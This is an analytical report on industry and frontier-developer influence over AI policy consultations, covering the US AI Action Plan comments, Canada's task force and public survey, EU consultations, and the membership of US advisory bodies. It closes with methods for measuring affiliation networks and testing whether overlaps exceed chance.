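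The paper's main result compares comments of equal length, so on its own it doesn't rule out flooding by companies that write more. In its model, a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations, so a company that wrote twice as much as a civil society group would roughly make up the difference. The paper also gives raw totals for research articles, and most of those citations came from outside business. Businesses cited 748, civil society groups 1,302 and universities 1,146.

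However, a count of citations would miss a company that overwhelmed officials with two hundred pages of engineering objections and cost estimates but no footnotes. Averages over 40 dockets could also hide a few very technical ones in which companies did overwhelm everyone else, and Wagner's theory is mostly about very technical rules.

Agencies also face less legal pressure in much of AI policy than in her examples. Flooding works partly because an agency must answer material comments or risk losing in court. An agency that has only requested information can ignore a comment of any length, as NTIA seems to have done with most of what it received. So there may be little flooding in AI consultations because commenters don't have much to gain from it yet. That could change if agencies start to write binding rules for frontier models.

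### Do the comments show what developers know?

The same findings are relevant to the argument that developers deserve extra weight because they know more. Tran and colleagues think businesses' low citation counts conflict with industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking". This is a fair criticism of the published comments, but citations are only one kind of evidence.

Suppose Marlow, the invented developer that wanted 72 hours to report incidents, says in its comment that in its last fifty incidents, engineers needed 40 hours on average to work out what the model had done. That could be more useful to an official setting a deadline than thirty journal articles, but it would add nothing to Marlow's citation count. Personal testimony can also go uncounted. An animator who describes losing half her clients to image generators is giving evidence about harm, but probably in under two pages,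 and the study would have excluded a comment that short before counting anything.

So the low counts show that business comments gave officials fewer sources to look up, not that companies kept their knowledge to themselves. That matters because the official can't verify Marlow's 40 hours unless Marlow also hands over the incident logs. In the US open-weights consultation, OpenAI wrote that keeping its models proprietary had let it continue to study and reduce risks it discovered after release, often in ways that would have been impossible had it published the weights. OpenAI is well placed to know whether this is true, but it also sells access to proprietary models, so an official should ask for details of the risks and how the company dealt with them.

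Tran and colleagues cannot tell how much developers contribute, because their business category includes every kind of company that comments on AI. To find out, someone would have to read the developers' own comments and record how much unpublished data they contain and how much of that data an outsider could check. But the study weakens the claim that only developers have something to teach officials. A government that gave weight to knowledge would also have to give considerable weight to universities and civil society groups, at least on questions that published research can answer.

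### The information may travel privately

A company that can call the official in charge has little reason to put its best material in a public comment, where competitors can read it. Tran and colleagues note that industry also has large advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. Wagner's idea of information capture includes calls and meetings as well as comments, and she thinks the law unintentionally encourages agencies to negotiate in private.

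Courts require a proposed rule to be close to its final form, so that people can comment on what the agency will adopt. If the agency changes the rule substantially later, it may have to hold a new round of comments. It therefore has a strong incentive to settle the difficult points beforehand with the parties who know most and are most likely to sue. It generally doesn't have to log those contacts publicly until it has published the proposal. E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA whom Wagner quotes, compared the comment stage to Kabuki theatre, a stylised performance of something that really happens elsewhere.

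Private bargaining can resume once a rule is final. Wagner cites research by Cary Coglianese, who found that parties sued to challenge 35 per cent of the EPA's significant rules on hazardous waste and air pollution. The challengers voluntarily dropped nearly half of those cases, which suggests that many were settled.

The AI consultations also took input through less visible channels. Australia held three roundtables with ministers, attended by 64 people, and eight others, attended by 140, but released no details about the attendees. Colombia's ministry had already consulted industry leaders, academics and others separately from its public call. NTIA did not have to disclose every conversation with companies or civil society, so Aaronson could not establish how much contact it had with them beyond the speeches.

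None of this shows that developers dominated those conversations. Universities and advocacy groups also meet officials, and the 64 people in the ministerial roundtables may have included many of their representatives. The theory would also become impossible to refute if long business comments counted as flooding and short ones counted as a sign that the company has better ways to be heard. To test it, researchers would need to know who met officials before a draft appeared and what information they supplied.

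## Whose concerns reached the policy after a consultation?

Outsiders rarely learn what companies tell officials in private, but anyone can compare published comments with the policy that followed. America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a good case because the White House published the comments, and several groups of researchers have analyzed them.

### From the order to the plan

On January 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan. The order also set the plan's aim by making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as quoted by the law firm Mintz (2025). On February 6, the White House science office issued a request for information, seeking suggestions that would serve this aim and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies, according to NITRD, the federal computing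 research office that helped run the consultation. The comment period closed on March 15, the White House published 10,068 comments on April 24, and the plan followed on July 23.

According to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the think tank IFP, individuals sent 9,313 of the comments, or 93 per cent. About 95 per cent of the individuals wrote about copyright, often about its importance to artists. IFP judged more than 90 per cent of the individuals' comments to be extremely short, negative and without substance. It attributed 721 comments to organisations and extracted 4,784 specific recommendations from them, on subjects from power lines to immigration.

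The plan has no legal force, but Trump signed three executive orders alongside it that bind federal agencies. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), one speeds up the building of data centres and another promotes exports of American AI. The third requires agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first.

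### Topics in the comments and in the plan

In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) compared the comments with the finished plan. They built software to clean up the comments, then used topic modelling and frequency counts to find what different groups wrote about. A topic model finds clusters of words that tend to appear in the same documents. One cluster might contain "artist", "theft" and "copyright", and another "grid", "permit" and "megawatt". Researchers name each cluster and can then compare how prominent it is in different sets of documents.

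Individuals wrote mostly about how AI affects people's lives, while other groups, including companies and academics, focused more on developing it. Karakanta and colleagues conclude that the plan mainly reflects the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and reflects individuals' concerns less.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found a similar pattern when it compared the plan with 755 comments from organisations. The White House had clearly taken up three common requests: training in AI skills, investment in data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and business. The plan left out three other common concerns: a federal privacy law, guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, and copyright, which was also the main concern of nearly all the individuals who commented.

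The plan has no copyright provision for either the artists or OpenAI and Google, which were on opposite sides of the issue. The omission hurt the artists more, because a developer can continue to train on copyrighted work until a court or legislature stops it. In his speech announcing the plan, Trump also said that copyright enforcement should not go so far that it inhibits innovation. A topic model would not show this difference between the two sides, because it would record both as unrepresented.

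### What companies and civil society asked for

*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School study of the same comments, describes what people wanted done about each topic. It came out in June 2025, a month before the plan, so it can't show whose requests succeeded.

They read 45 comments closely. Thirty-four came from companies, investors or industry associations, 11 from universities, advocacy groups and think tanks, and none from private individuals. For the full set, they used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to sort commenters by type and assign each comment up to two of six "worldviews", such as accelerationist, safety advocate or national security hawk. The model also discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. That left 16 from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from civil society.

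Before choosing Gemini, the researchers compared its labels with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The labels matched about 99 per cent of the time for type of commenter and about 85 per cent for worldview. This is only modest evidence that the labels are right, since both models could make the same mistake.

The groups are also odd. "Civil society" includes individuals, trade associations and any large company outside technology, so the US Chamber of Commerce and JPMorgan are in the same group as the animators. "Big Tech" includes Uber and Verizon but only a few frontier developers. About 95 per cent of the individuals wrote about one subject, so it is hard to accept Carvão and colleagues' description of the comments as "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI".

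The close reading is more informative than the machine's labels. Companies broadly wanted American leadership, more infrastructure and light regulation. Carvão and colleagues describe the companies' agreement with civil society as limited and "mostly rhetorical", because the two sides used words like "safety" and "accountability" for different things. IBM, for example, supported voluntary impact assessments instead of mandatory outside audits, while the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, wanted legally enforced audits for bias. Google, Meta and OpenAI also asked for federal rules that would override state laws, whereas civil society groups tended to welcome state experiments.

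"Mostly rhetorical" seems slightly too strong, though. IAPP found that a significant number of organisations supported the voluntary AI risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to Tech Policy Press' *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy*, the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology wanted NIST to keep developing voluntary standards. The software company ServiceNow asked for something similar.

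The Harvard study fits the finding of Karakanta and colleagues that individuals and companies had different concerns. But the companies in the study also differed from one another, so "the private sector" is a less useful category. A plan could reflect the sector's concerns and still disappoint several of these companies. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon mostly argued for speed, while Microsoft and IBM put more weight on public trust. Venture capital firms opposed regulation most strongly, and one of them, True Ventures, called state-mandated impact assessments a "gut punch to startups". Anthropic wanted the government to require tests of powerful models if there was evidence that they posed critical national security risks.

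### One topic, opposite requests

Open model weights show the problem with inferring influence from topics. Meta opposed export controls on open weights, arguing that such controls would weaken the United States and help China. Anthropic asked for export restrictions on certain weights and for tighter controls on computing power. OpenAI wrote that the United States needed both open and closed models. A topic model could match all three companies equally well to a plan that discussed the same topic, even though their positions differed.

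The White House plan supported open-source and open-weight research, which is closest to what Meta wanted. This doesn't fully contradict Anthropic's request, because a government can fund open research and still restrict exports of the most dangerous models. But it suggests that the plan could address a developer's topic without adopting its position.

Many commenters wanted to keep NIST's framework. The White House kept it but told NIST to remove the references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A civil rights group that praised the framework for its attention to discrimination would match the plan on topic but strongly oppose its changes to the framework.

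Careful readers can disagree about whether a request succeeded. IAPP lists pressure on state AI laws among the ideas that went beyond the comments, yet several developers had asked for federal rules to override those laws. In July 2025 the White House took a weaker step, telling agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal funds. This could count as a partial success for the developers or as the administration's own policy. Researchers using preference attainment, which compares requests with results, would at least have to choose a scale for success and defend it.

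### Persuasion or prior agreement?

A match between comments and policy would not show that the comments changed anything, especially here, because the administration had announced so much in advance. The January order had already promised to spare companies burdensome requirements, and Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" (Tech Brew, 2025).

Companies knew this and wrote their comments to suit. Washington Technology's *Inside industry's wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) found that common themes in their submissions matched the administration's optimistic, pro-industry stance. OpenAI wrote that it agreed with the administration that AI creates "prosperity and freedom worth fighting for", and used the word "freedom" 22 times in 15 pages. So the plan probably resembles the companies' comments partly because the companies were imitating the government.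 Such imitation could also distort the worldview labels in the Harvard study, because Gemini's instructions were to classify any comment that stressed American leadership in international competition as "national security hawk".

The request for information would also have produced some shared topics, because it specifically mentioned data centres, chips, open-source development and procurement. If organisations answered it point by point and officials then wrote a plan on the same points, the plan would have covered similar topics to the responses even if the officials had read none of them.

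A better test would start from what the administration wanted before it read the comments:

| Issue | Administration's earlier position | Requests in the comments | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter regulation | In favour | Most companies in favour | Included |
| Ideologically neutral models | In favour | A priority for few organisations | Included |
| Mandatory security tests | Wary of safety rules | Anthropic and others in favour | No requirement |
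| Open model weights | Not settled by the order's stated aims | Meta against export controls, Anthropic for some | Support for open-weight research |

On the first three issues, the administration did what one would have predicted without reading any comments. The rule on ideological neutrality is the clearest evidence against the idea that developers simply got their way. It restricts what companies can sell to the government, though it came with a plan otherwise meant to lighten their burdens. The rule originated in the January order, which had already called for AI "free from ideological bias". Anthropic had asked for mandatory tests, but the administration did not require them.

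The comments could more plausibly have persuaded the administration on open weights, because developers disagreed and the order's aims could have supported either side. But Meta had allies, including IBM and the internet company Cloudflare, so its letter may not have been decisive. None of the four issues involved a request that the administration had opposed and then granted after reading the comments, which would be the strongest evidence of influence.

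Researchers could also check what the same companies requested under President Biden. If a developer made the same request in 2024 and 2025 but it was granted only in 2025, the change of president would explain the result better than the letter. Some requests would probably have succeeded under either president. For example, Biden's order on AI and Trump's plan both support training workers in AI, so the many comments calling for it in 2025 deserve little credit. An internal draft of the plan from before March 15 would be even more useful.

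Developers could have too much weight even where the government already agreed with them. They may have helped shape the January order, or the views of the people who wrote it, long before the consultation opened. The comments can't show whether this happened, because they were all submitted later.

### What happened after the plan

The plan was only advice, so it matters which recommendations the government carried out. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 on August 27, 2026. The administration had completed a public output for seven, partly implemented 54 and was still working on nine. The remaining 33 could not be verified publicly. Progress was best where an agency only had to publish something, such as guidance or a call for applications, and slower where someone had to build infrastructure, such as power lines. That pattern is little evidence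 of whose requests the government favoured.

Developers who had asked for federal preemption of state AI laws later got considerably more than the plan had offered. In December 2025 Trump signed an order to identify state AI policies that his administration might challenge. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to fight such laws in court, and in March the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some of them. Congress would still have to pass that standard.

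The artists got less than the developers did. In its March framework, the White House (2026) suggested that Congress consider protecting people from unauthorised AI copies of their voice or likeness, which responds to one of the worries about AI and creative work. But it also said that legislation should not address when or whether AI companies need a licence for copyrighted material, and asked Congress to watch how the courts handled the issue. One would expect this difference, though, from an administration that already shared the developers' view of regulation.

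### The EU's 2020 consultation

In 2020, the European Commission consulted on a White Paper about AI, a year before it proposed the AI Act. Unlike the US consultation, this one led to a binding law, which the EU adopted in 2024. *What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026) compared 326 of the 440 position papers submitted with the Act. It is a master's thesis from Leiden University, so it has less authority than a peer-reviewed study.

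Lake wrote rules that picked out sentences expressing a view, about 9 per cent of the sentences in an average paper, and assigned each one to a theme, such as fundamental rights, human oversight or regulatory burden. He then grouped the papers by how much they emphasised each theme. Companies and business associations supplied about 70 per cent of the papers in the group that most emphasised workable, proportionate rules, and non-governmental organisations supplied 43.5 per cent of those in the group that most emphasised rights. But businesses also supplied about 14.5 per cent of the papers in the rights group. The largest group focused on the technical design of regulation and included papers from companies, universities, campaigners and public bodies.

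Lake found that ideas framed as duties, procedures or oversight were more visible in the final Act than broad ethical principles or visions of European innovation. He attributes this to "institutional filtering" rather than to capture by lobbyists. EU law needs obligations that authorities can enforce, so drafters tend to leave out ideas they can't turn into obligations, whoever suggested them. Something similar may have happened in Washington, where most individuals' letters were too short to contain a proposal. Such filtering can't explain the missing copyright provision, though, because organisations also raised the issue and copyright is already a body of law.

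A simpler explanation for Lake's result is that statutes consist largely of duties and procedures, so almost any law will resemble a paper about oversight more than one about Europe's technological future. His measure also compares how much emphasis two texts give to each theme, so a company's paper that spent half its length opposing human oversight could be scored as similar to a law that requires it. Lake says explicitly that he measures correspondence in themes, not influence.

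The filter might also favour industry without anyone intending it. Lake cites research by Dür and Bunea, who found that EU consultations are open to everyone but favour participants with money and technical expertise. Those participants can also write workable clauses more easily, so they will do better if drafters keep whatever is easiest to put into law, even when drafters treat every submission fairly.

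The 2020 papers reveal little about frontier developers in particular. The consultation closed more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and EU lawmakers added the Act's rules on general-purpose models only later, during the negotiations.

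## Who sits on AI taskforces and advisory bodies?

A comment sent to a government is one of hundreds or thousands, and officials rarely reply. Taskforce members usually get to meet officials, hear what they are considering and answer their objections. Governments also tend to publish members' names, which makes seats easy to count.

### Four bodies by employer

The count depends on how we classify members. We code each member by main employer at the time of appointment, or by last main employer if retired, and only then consider other ties. People from frontier developers get their own row because a company that builds chatbots and a bank that buys them can want opposite things from a regulator.

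Two of the four bodies are Canadian. The AI Strategy Task Force advised on a new national strategy in autumn 2025, and the Prime Minister's National Council on AI has advised on that strategy's development since October 2026. The other two are American. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is a panel of outside advisers, and the Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal work on AI.

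*AI Strategy Taskforce*, from Canada's innovation and industry department (ISED), lists the task force's members and their posts. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the National Council's members, and BetaKit's *Federal government launches new national AI council* gives most of their affiliations. Reuters' *Trump names Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang to science and tech council* describes the President's first 13 appointees as coming from industry and names five of them. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relies on the *Wall Street Journal*, names nine members of the Force.

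| Main employer | Canada's task force (28) | Canada's National Council (13) | President's council (first 13) | Super Intelligence Force (9 named) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 1 | 0 | At least 2 | 0 |
| Other companies and investors | 11 | 5 | Up to 11 | 0 |
| Business and start-up groups | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Universities | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Research institutes, think tanks and non-profits | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
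| Unions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Government | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| *Of those outside industry, known ties to technology firms or investors* | At least 1 | At least 3 | None outside industry | At least 2 |

Some of these classifications were close calls. Cohere, the only developer on the Canadian task force, is much smaller than its American rivals. It counts as a developer here because ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes Canada as home to "one of only a handful of frontier model companies in the world", presumably meaning Cohere. The head of CPP Investments, which manages the national pension fund, counts as an investor, although his employer is a public body.

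### Canada's task force

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, launched the 26-member task force on September 26, 2025. The Government of Canada (2025) assigned each member to one of eight themes, such as commercialisation or security, and asked them to consult their networks during a 30-day "national sprint".

Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, called the task force "skewed towards industry voices and the adoption of AI technologies", according to CityNews' *Experts says Ottawa’s new AI task force is skewed towards industry* (2025). She wrote that it had no experts on labour or AI's environmental effects, and few on social science or ethics. Only three members were working on safety and public trust. She also said that telling members to consult their networks "sounds a lot like insider networking".

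The government then added two people. The first was a researcher from the Canadian Union of Public Employees, who brought the task force to 27 members by October 8. Scassa recounts in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the government hurriedly added a Black law student after a large group of Black academics complained that nobody represented Canada's Black communities. Both appointments responded to complaints about who was absent, but they barely changed the balance, as companies and investors went from 12 of 26 seats to 12 of 28.

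Solomon said the group was balanced in "all sorts of ways", with members from across the country, according to BetaKit's *Minister Evan Solomon reveals Canada’s AI Task Force*. He defended the short deadline as a cure for "committee-itis". Luc Vinet, who runs the AI research consortium IVADO, told CityNews his reaction was "quite positive overall". The economist Joel Blit also liked the urgency, but he thought the membership leaned towards industry and asked who would make sure that every Canadian benefited.

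Whether industry had a majority depends on how the three members from business groups are classified. Companies and investors alone held 43 per cent of the final seats. The share rises to 54 per cent with the members from the Council of Canadian Innovators, the start-up programme Creative Destruction Lab and Build Canada, a policy group started by technology entrepreneurs. It reaches 57 per cent if Ajay Agrawal, a University of Toronto professor who founded Creative Destruction Lab, is also counted as industry.

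Scassa's complaint looks stronger when the members are grouped by theme. Ten worked on adoption, commercialisation and scaling up Canadian companies, and all of them except Agrawal worked for a company, an investor or a business group. The union researcher worked on education and skills.

A majority also mattered less than it would on a committee that votes. The 28 members submitted 32 separate reports, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, so a lone dissenter could make a full case to the government. The members' influence depended on which reports officials used.

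The list is much weaker evidence about frontier developers than about industry in general. Most of the companies on it use AI, sell software or run data centres, and many would like the government to buy from Canadian firms instead of American ones. Cohere had a single seat, but its chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, was at first one of only three members on the safety theme. Another task force member, Patrick Pichette, was a partner at Inovia Capital, which led a large funding round for Cohere in 2023.

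The big American developers had no seats, but some still had access to the minister. According to BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, Solomon later met OpenAI to press for more safety measures after a mass shooting whose perpetrator had used ChatGPT, and met Anthropic about its model Claude Mythos. He had summoned both companies, so the meetings are hardly a sign of favour, but they gave the companies time with him that most members of the public never get.

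### The public consultation and its AI-made summary

Alongside the task force, the government ran a 26-question online survey throughout October 2025. Over 11,300 people and organisations took part and gave more than 64,600 responses, according to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). Individuals made up 83 per cent of respondents. Of all respondents, 52 per cent described themselves as "interested Canadians", 19 per cent as business representatives, 13 per cent as academics or researchers, and 3 per cent as industry associations.

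Only 1,860 participants, about one in six, named the sector they worked in. Of those, 35 per cent chose IT, technology or cybersecurity, but that figure is a poor guide to where the other participants worked.

Attard-Frost reports in *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that more than 150 people and organisations signed an open letter asking for a longer deadline, a fairer task force and a different survey. One group of critics boycotted the consultation and set up its own "People's Consultation on AI", so the official responses probably contain less opposition than they otherwise would. Scassa notes that the task force's reports came out only in February 2026, months after the original deadline, while the public got no extension.

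ISED used language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort Canadians' answers about AI into themes, and took parts of its summary directly from the models' output. The developers had no say in what went into the models or how officials used the results, so this isn't evidence that they influenced anything. Accuracy is a more ordinary concern. ISED said that human reviewers had checked the work, and that the system put at least 90 per cent of responses in the right category. A 10 per cent error rate would mean about 6,500 misfiled answers, and ISED did not explain how it had measured accuracy.

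The law professor Michael Geist thought the government's summary hid disagreement. In *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026), he gave all 32 task force reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity, another AI system, and compared the results with the summary. He found that some experts wanted to move quickly on regulation, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and hurt Canadian firms. The government's summary instead presented trust as a goal that everyone shared. It also toned down blunt criticism of slow procurement and reliance on grants.

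Geist's test has an obvious weakness because he asked the chatbots to look for disagreement. A summary written to that instruction will contain more disagreement than one written to identify common themes, even if both are accurate. But Jaxson Khan, a former ISED adviser who read all the reports, came to a similar view. He said that "the diagnosis is often remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not", according to BetaKit's *An insider’s take on Canada’s AI task force report*.

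The smoothing doesn't seem to have favoured one side. Geist's examples include business complaints about capital and regulation. Scassa noticed that members of the public had asked for "strict regulation", penalties and liability laws, but the conclusions covered certification, audits and AI literacy, which she regards as basically soft law. She called this "a rather convenient consensus" close to where the government was already heading. She also credited ISED for publishing the raw data and the individual reports, without which nobody could have checked the summary.

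BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, counted how often certain words appeared in that data. Terms about economic benefits were in 35.6 per cent of entries and terms about harms in 34.6 per cent. Environmental harms came up in 27 per cent, and productivity in only 21 per cent. These figures are useful because ISED gave no numbers for its themes, but keyword counts, like topic models, don't distinguish support from opposition. Many of the government's questions were also about growth, which probably raised the count of economic terms.

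### What Canada's strategy took from each track

The government published its strategy, *AI for All*, on June 4, 2026. In it, Solomon credits both the public consultation and the task force, and much of what it promises had support in both. Participants in both had asked for AI literacy programmes, and the strategy offers free training. They also wanted the government to be an early customer for Canadian AI companies and to build computing capacity under Canadian control, and the strategy includes plans for each.

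At least one task force member from outside industry also got something close to his main request. Owen's *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* proposed amending an online harms bill and a privacy bill to cover AI risks. The strategy's first pillar includes modern privacy and online safety laws, though many members of the public had also asked for stronger privacy protection.

The speed of adoption is a better test, because advice from the two tracks differed. Many survey respondents warned against premature deployment, while task force reports called for faster adoption, with the government leading by example. The strategy aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034. That is clearly closer to the task force's advice, though ISED also calls trust the foundation for adoption. But the government had listed adoption and "scaling Canadian AI champions"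 among its themes before either track began. As with the American action plan, the official preference came first, and the advice may have changed little.

The task force's membership had some effect on who advised the government next. Agrawal and Pichette both joined the National Council in October 2026, by which time Pichette had left Inovia to run a government agency. Unions got a separate council on AI and labour, and the cultural sector had got its own in March. Both groups had a strong case for a place on the task force, so this was progress, but it also kept them apart from the National Council, which has the broadest remit. The National Council has no union member, and Prime Minister Mark Carney plans to take an active part in setting its agenda, according to AM800 CKLW's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (2026). Solomon attended the labour council's first meeting,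 which dealt with training, worker rights and job transitions.

### A standards committee and a summit

In the EU, a committee called JTC 21 does more than advise, because it writes technical standards for the AI Act. A company that follows the finished standards is presumed to comply with the parts of the law they cover, so the people who draft them have a good deal of practical power. In January 2025, the watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55 per cent of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies.

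Defenders of such committees usually argue that standards need engineers, most of whom work for companies. National standards bodies also vote on the final text, and European consumer and union organisations have a right to take part. Even so, taking part is expensive, because drafting a standard takes years of meetings, and a company can pay an employee to attend them all. But the 55 per cent includes firms of every kind, and the standards mostly concern high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring or medical devices, while separate rules cover general-purpose models. The count is therefore a better measure of industry's role in the AI Act than of developers' influence on frontier rules.

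The guest list for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 caused an early dispute. The government invited the main developers, other governments, academics and some civil society groups. Over 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, signed a letter complaining that the summit had shut out the people AI was most likely to affect. The published list named organisations but did not show who had spoken to whom. On the second day, the prime minister held a smaller meeting with selected governments and companies.

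### The President's council and the Super Intelligence Force

The American bodies show why an accurate membership list can still mislead. On March 25, 2026, Trump appointed the first members of his science and technology council, including two people from frontier developers, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Google co-founder Sergey Brin (The White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*, 2026). The council can have up to 24 members, so Trump could still appoint people from elsewhere.

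"Other industry" means something different here than in Canada. Three more appointees were Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD and Larry Ellison of Oracle. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that developers use to train their models, and Oracle rents out computing power, so all three profit when developers grow. They can still disagree with a developer about policy. Anthropic, for instance, requested tighter controls on computing power, which would limit where a chipmaker can sell.

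By contrast, the Super Intelligence Force appears to have no industry members, based on their current employers. All nine named members are government officials. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, which also includes Vice President JD Vance and the heads of several departments and agencies.

Some of those officials came from the technology business. Scott Kupor, one of the vice chairs, was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and another, Emil Michael, was a senior executive at Uber, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. A past job is weak evidence of industry influence by itself, since it may have given them useful knowledge and they now answer to a different employer. Elected politicians can have industry ties too. House Democrats set up an AI panel made up entirely of legislators, one of whom, Josh Gottheimer,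 is a former Microsoft executive who owns millions of dollars in company stock, according to MS NOW. He has said that an independent manager controls his portfolio. A current shareholding seems a more serious concern than an old job, but a list of members shows neither.

The Force's working arrangements matter more than its members' careers. At its first meeting, it agreed to commission a report from the President's council on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to NDTV. The White House confirmed this in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The Force has no industry members, but the council it asked to assess the dangers of the industry's products is made up of industry executives. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who co-chairs the council, is also an outside participant in the Force,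 as is the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

The Force has other sources of advice. The White House said it would also engage with consumer groups, civil liberties advocates and law enforcement, and Clayton can draw on the intelligence agencies. But the government's own centre for testing AI models is weak. According to the same Associated Press article, it has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The centre may therefore struggle to check the council's report in detail, as a strong, independent one could.

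None of this is enough to establish influence yet. Officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that the Force would leave AI risks primarily for industry to manage, so a report recommending self-regulation would not have changed its direction.

Some items on the Force's agenda have been uncomfortable for developers. On November 12, its members discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026) reports that by early December companies had also met officials about carrying out the White House accord. A list of the Force's members wouldn't show those conversations.

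### Does US law require balance?

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires the advisory committees it covers to have members who are "fairly balanced" in the points of view they represent and the functions they perform. Committees with outside members must usually also hold open meetings, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Intelligence Advisory Committees Identified*.

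The President's council falls under the Act because it consists largely of outsiders who advise the government as a group. The Force probably does not, since the Act exempts committees made up wholly of federal officials. Sacks and Rice could complicate this, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2005 that an outsider counts as a member only with a vote or a veto over the committee's decisions. In that case, environmental and transparency groups had argued that industry lobbyists were effectively members of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. Under this ruling, a government can give companies a large role in a committee's work without having to balance them with anyone else.

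Courts have enforced the balance requirement only occasionally. In 1989, consumer advocates lost an appeal over a federal food safety committee that had industry scientists but no consumer representatives. One judge in the majority thought the committee was balanced enough for its technical job, and the other thought "fairly balanced" was too vague for a court to apply. Courts have been more willing to hear such cases since then. In 2020, a federal judge in Washington ruled that a presidential commission on policing had broken the law because its members all came from law enforcement.

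A council of technology executives resembles that commission, but not exactly. The law requires balance in relation to a committee's function, so the government could argue that people who run technology companies are well suited to advise on technology. That argument is harder to make for a report on whether developers can control their own models, because the developers' commercial interests are directly at stake. Even a successful lawsuit might not change much. In the policing case, the judge eventually let the government publish the commission's report as long as it carried a notice about the violation.

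## How are ties between developers, advocates and funders measured?

Researchers often record ties in an affiliation network, a map of which people belong to which organisations. A tie is a recorded link, such as a job, a grant, an investment or a shared board member. The network can include ties that a list of taskforce members by employer would miss, such as a professor's research grant from a developer.

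### Building an affiliation network

The researcher lists the people and the organisations, then records who belongs to which organisation, usually in a grid with a row for each person and a column for each organisation. Anyone can then use the grid to count how many people each pair of organisations shares.

Large organisations tend to share people with everyone, so the last step is to correct for size. A common correction divides the number of shared members by the number of people who belong to either body. Suppose Marlow, the invented developer, has a safety advisory board of ten people:

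| Other body (invented) | Its members | Shared with Marlow's board | People in either body | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy institute | 14 | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| Trade association's expert group | 200 | 6 | 204 | 3% |

The association shares more people with the board, but the institute shares more relative to its size. Correcting for size can also mislead. Six of the board's ten members belong to the association's group, but the overlap would be only 5 per cent even if all ten did. It helps to report the shared members as a fraction of the smaller body too.

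Centrality measures how well connected a person or organisation is within the whole network, for example by counting its ties or how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. It can identify a fund whose former staff link a developer, a ministry and three institutes that otherwise have nobody in common. Counting the ties between any one pair would not reveal the fund's role.

Researchers have studied company boards this way for over a century. *Network Data* (2019) maps the boards of about 1,500 large US companies in 2016. The average company shared a director with four others, and over 80 per cent of the companies were linked, directly or through other companies, in a single network. In a network that dense, a chain of links connects almost any two members, so a chart that links a developer to an official through three intermediaries is very weak evidence of anything. The method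 also creates some of the density, because one director who sits on three boards connects all three companies to each other.

### Is the overlap more than chance?

Suppose a government appoints a taskforce of 27 people, 12 of whom have ties to a developer. Whether 12 is a lot depends on how common such ties are among the people it could have appointed. In this invented example, the country has 400 experts on AI policy, and 60 of them have such ties.

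If the government drew the names at random, the taskforce would have about 4 members with ties on average (27 × 60 / 400), with a standard deviation of about 1.8. Twelve is more than four standard deviations above that average, and only about one random draw in 7,700 would produce 12 or more.

If only current employees of developers count, there are 30 among the 400 experts and 3 on the taskforce. The expected number on the taskforce is 2, and about a third of random draws would produce 3 or more, so the result is unremarkable. Both this calculation and the first are correct, so a critic could accurately report the first and the minister the second.

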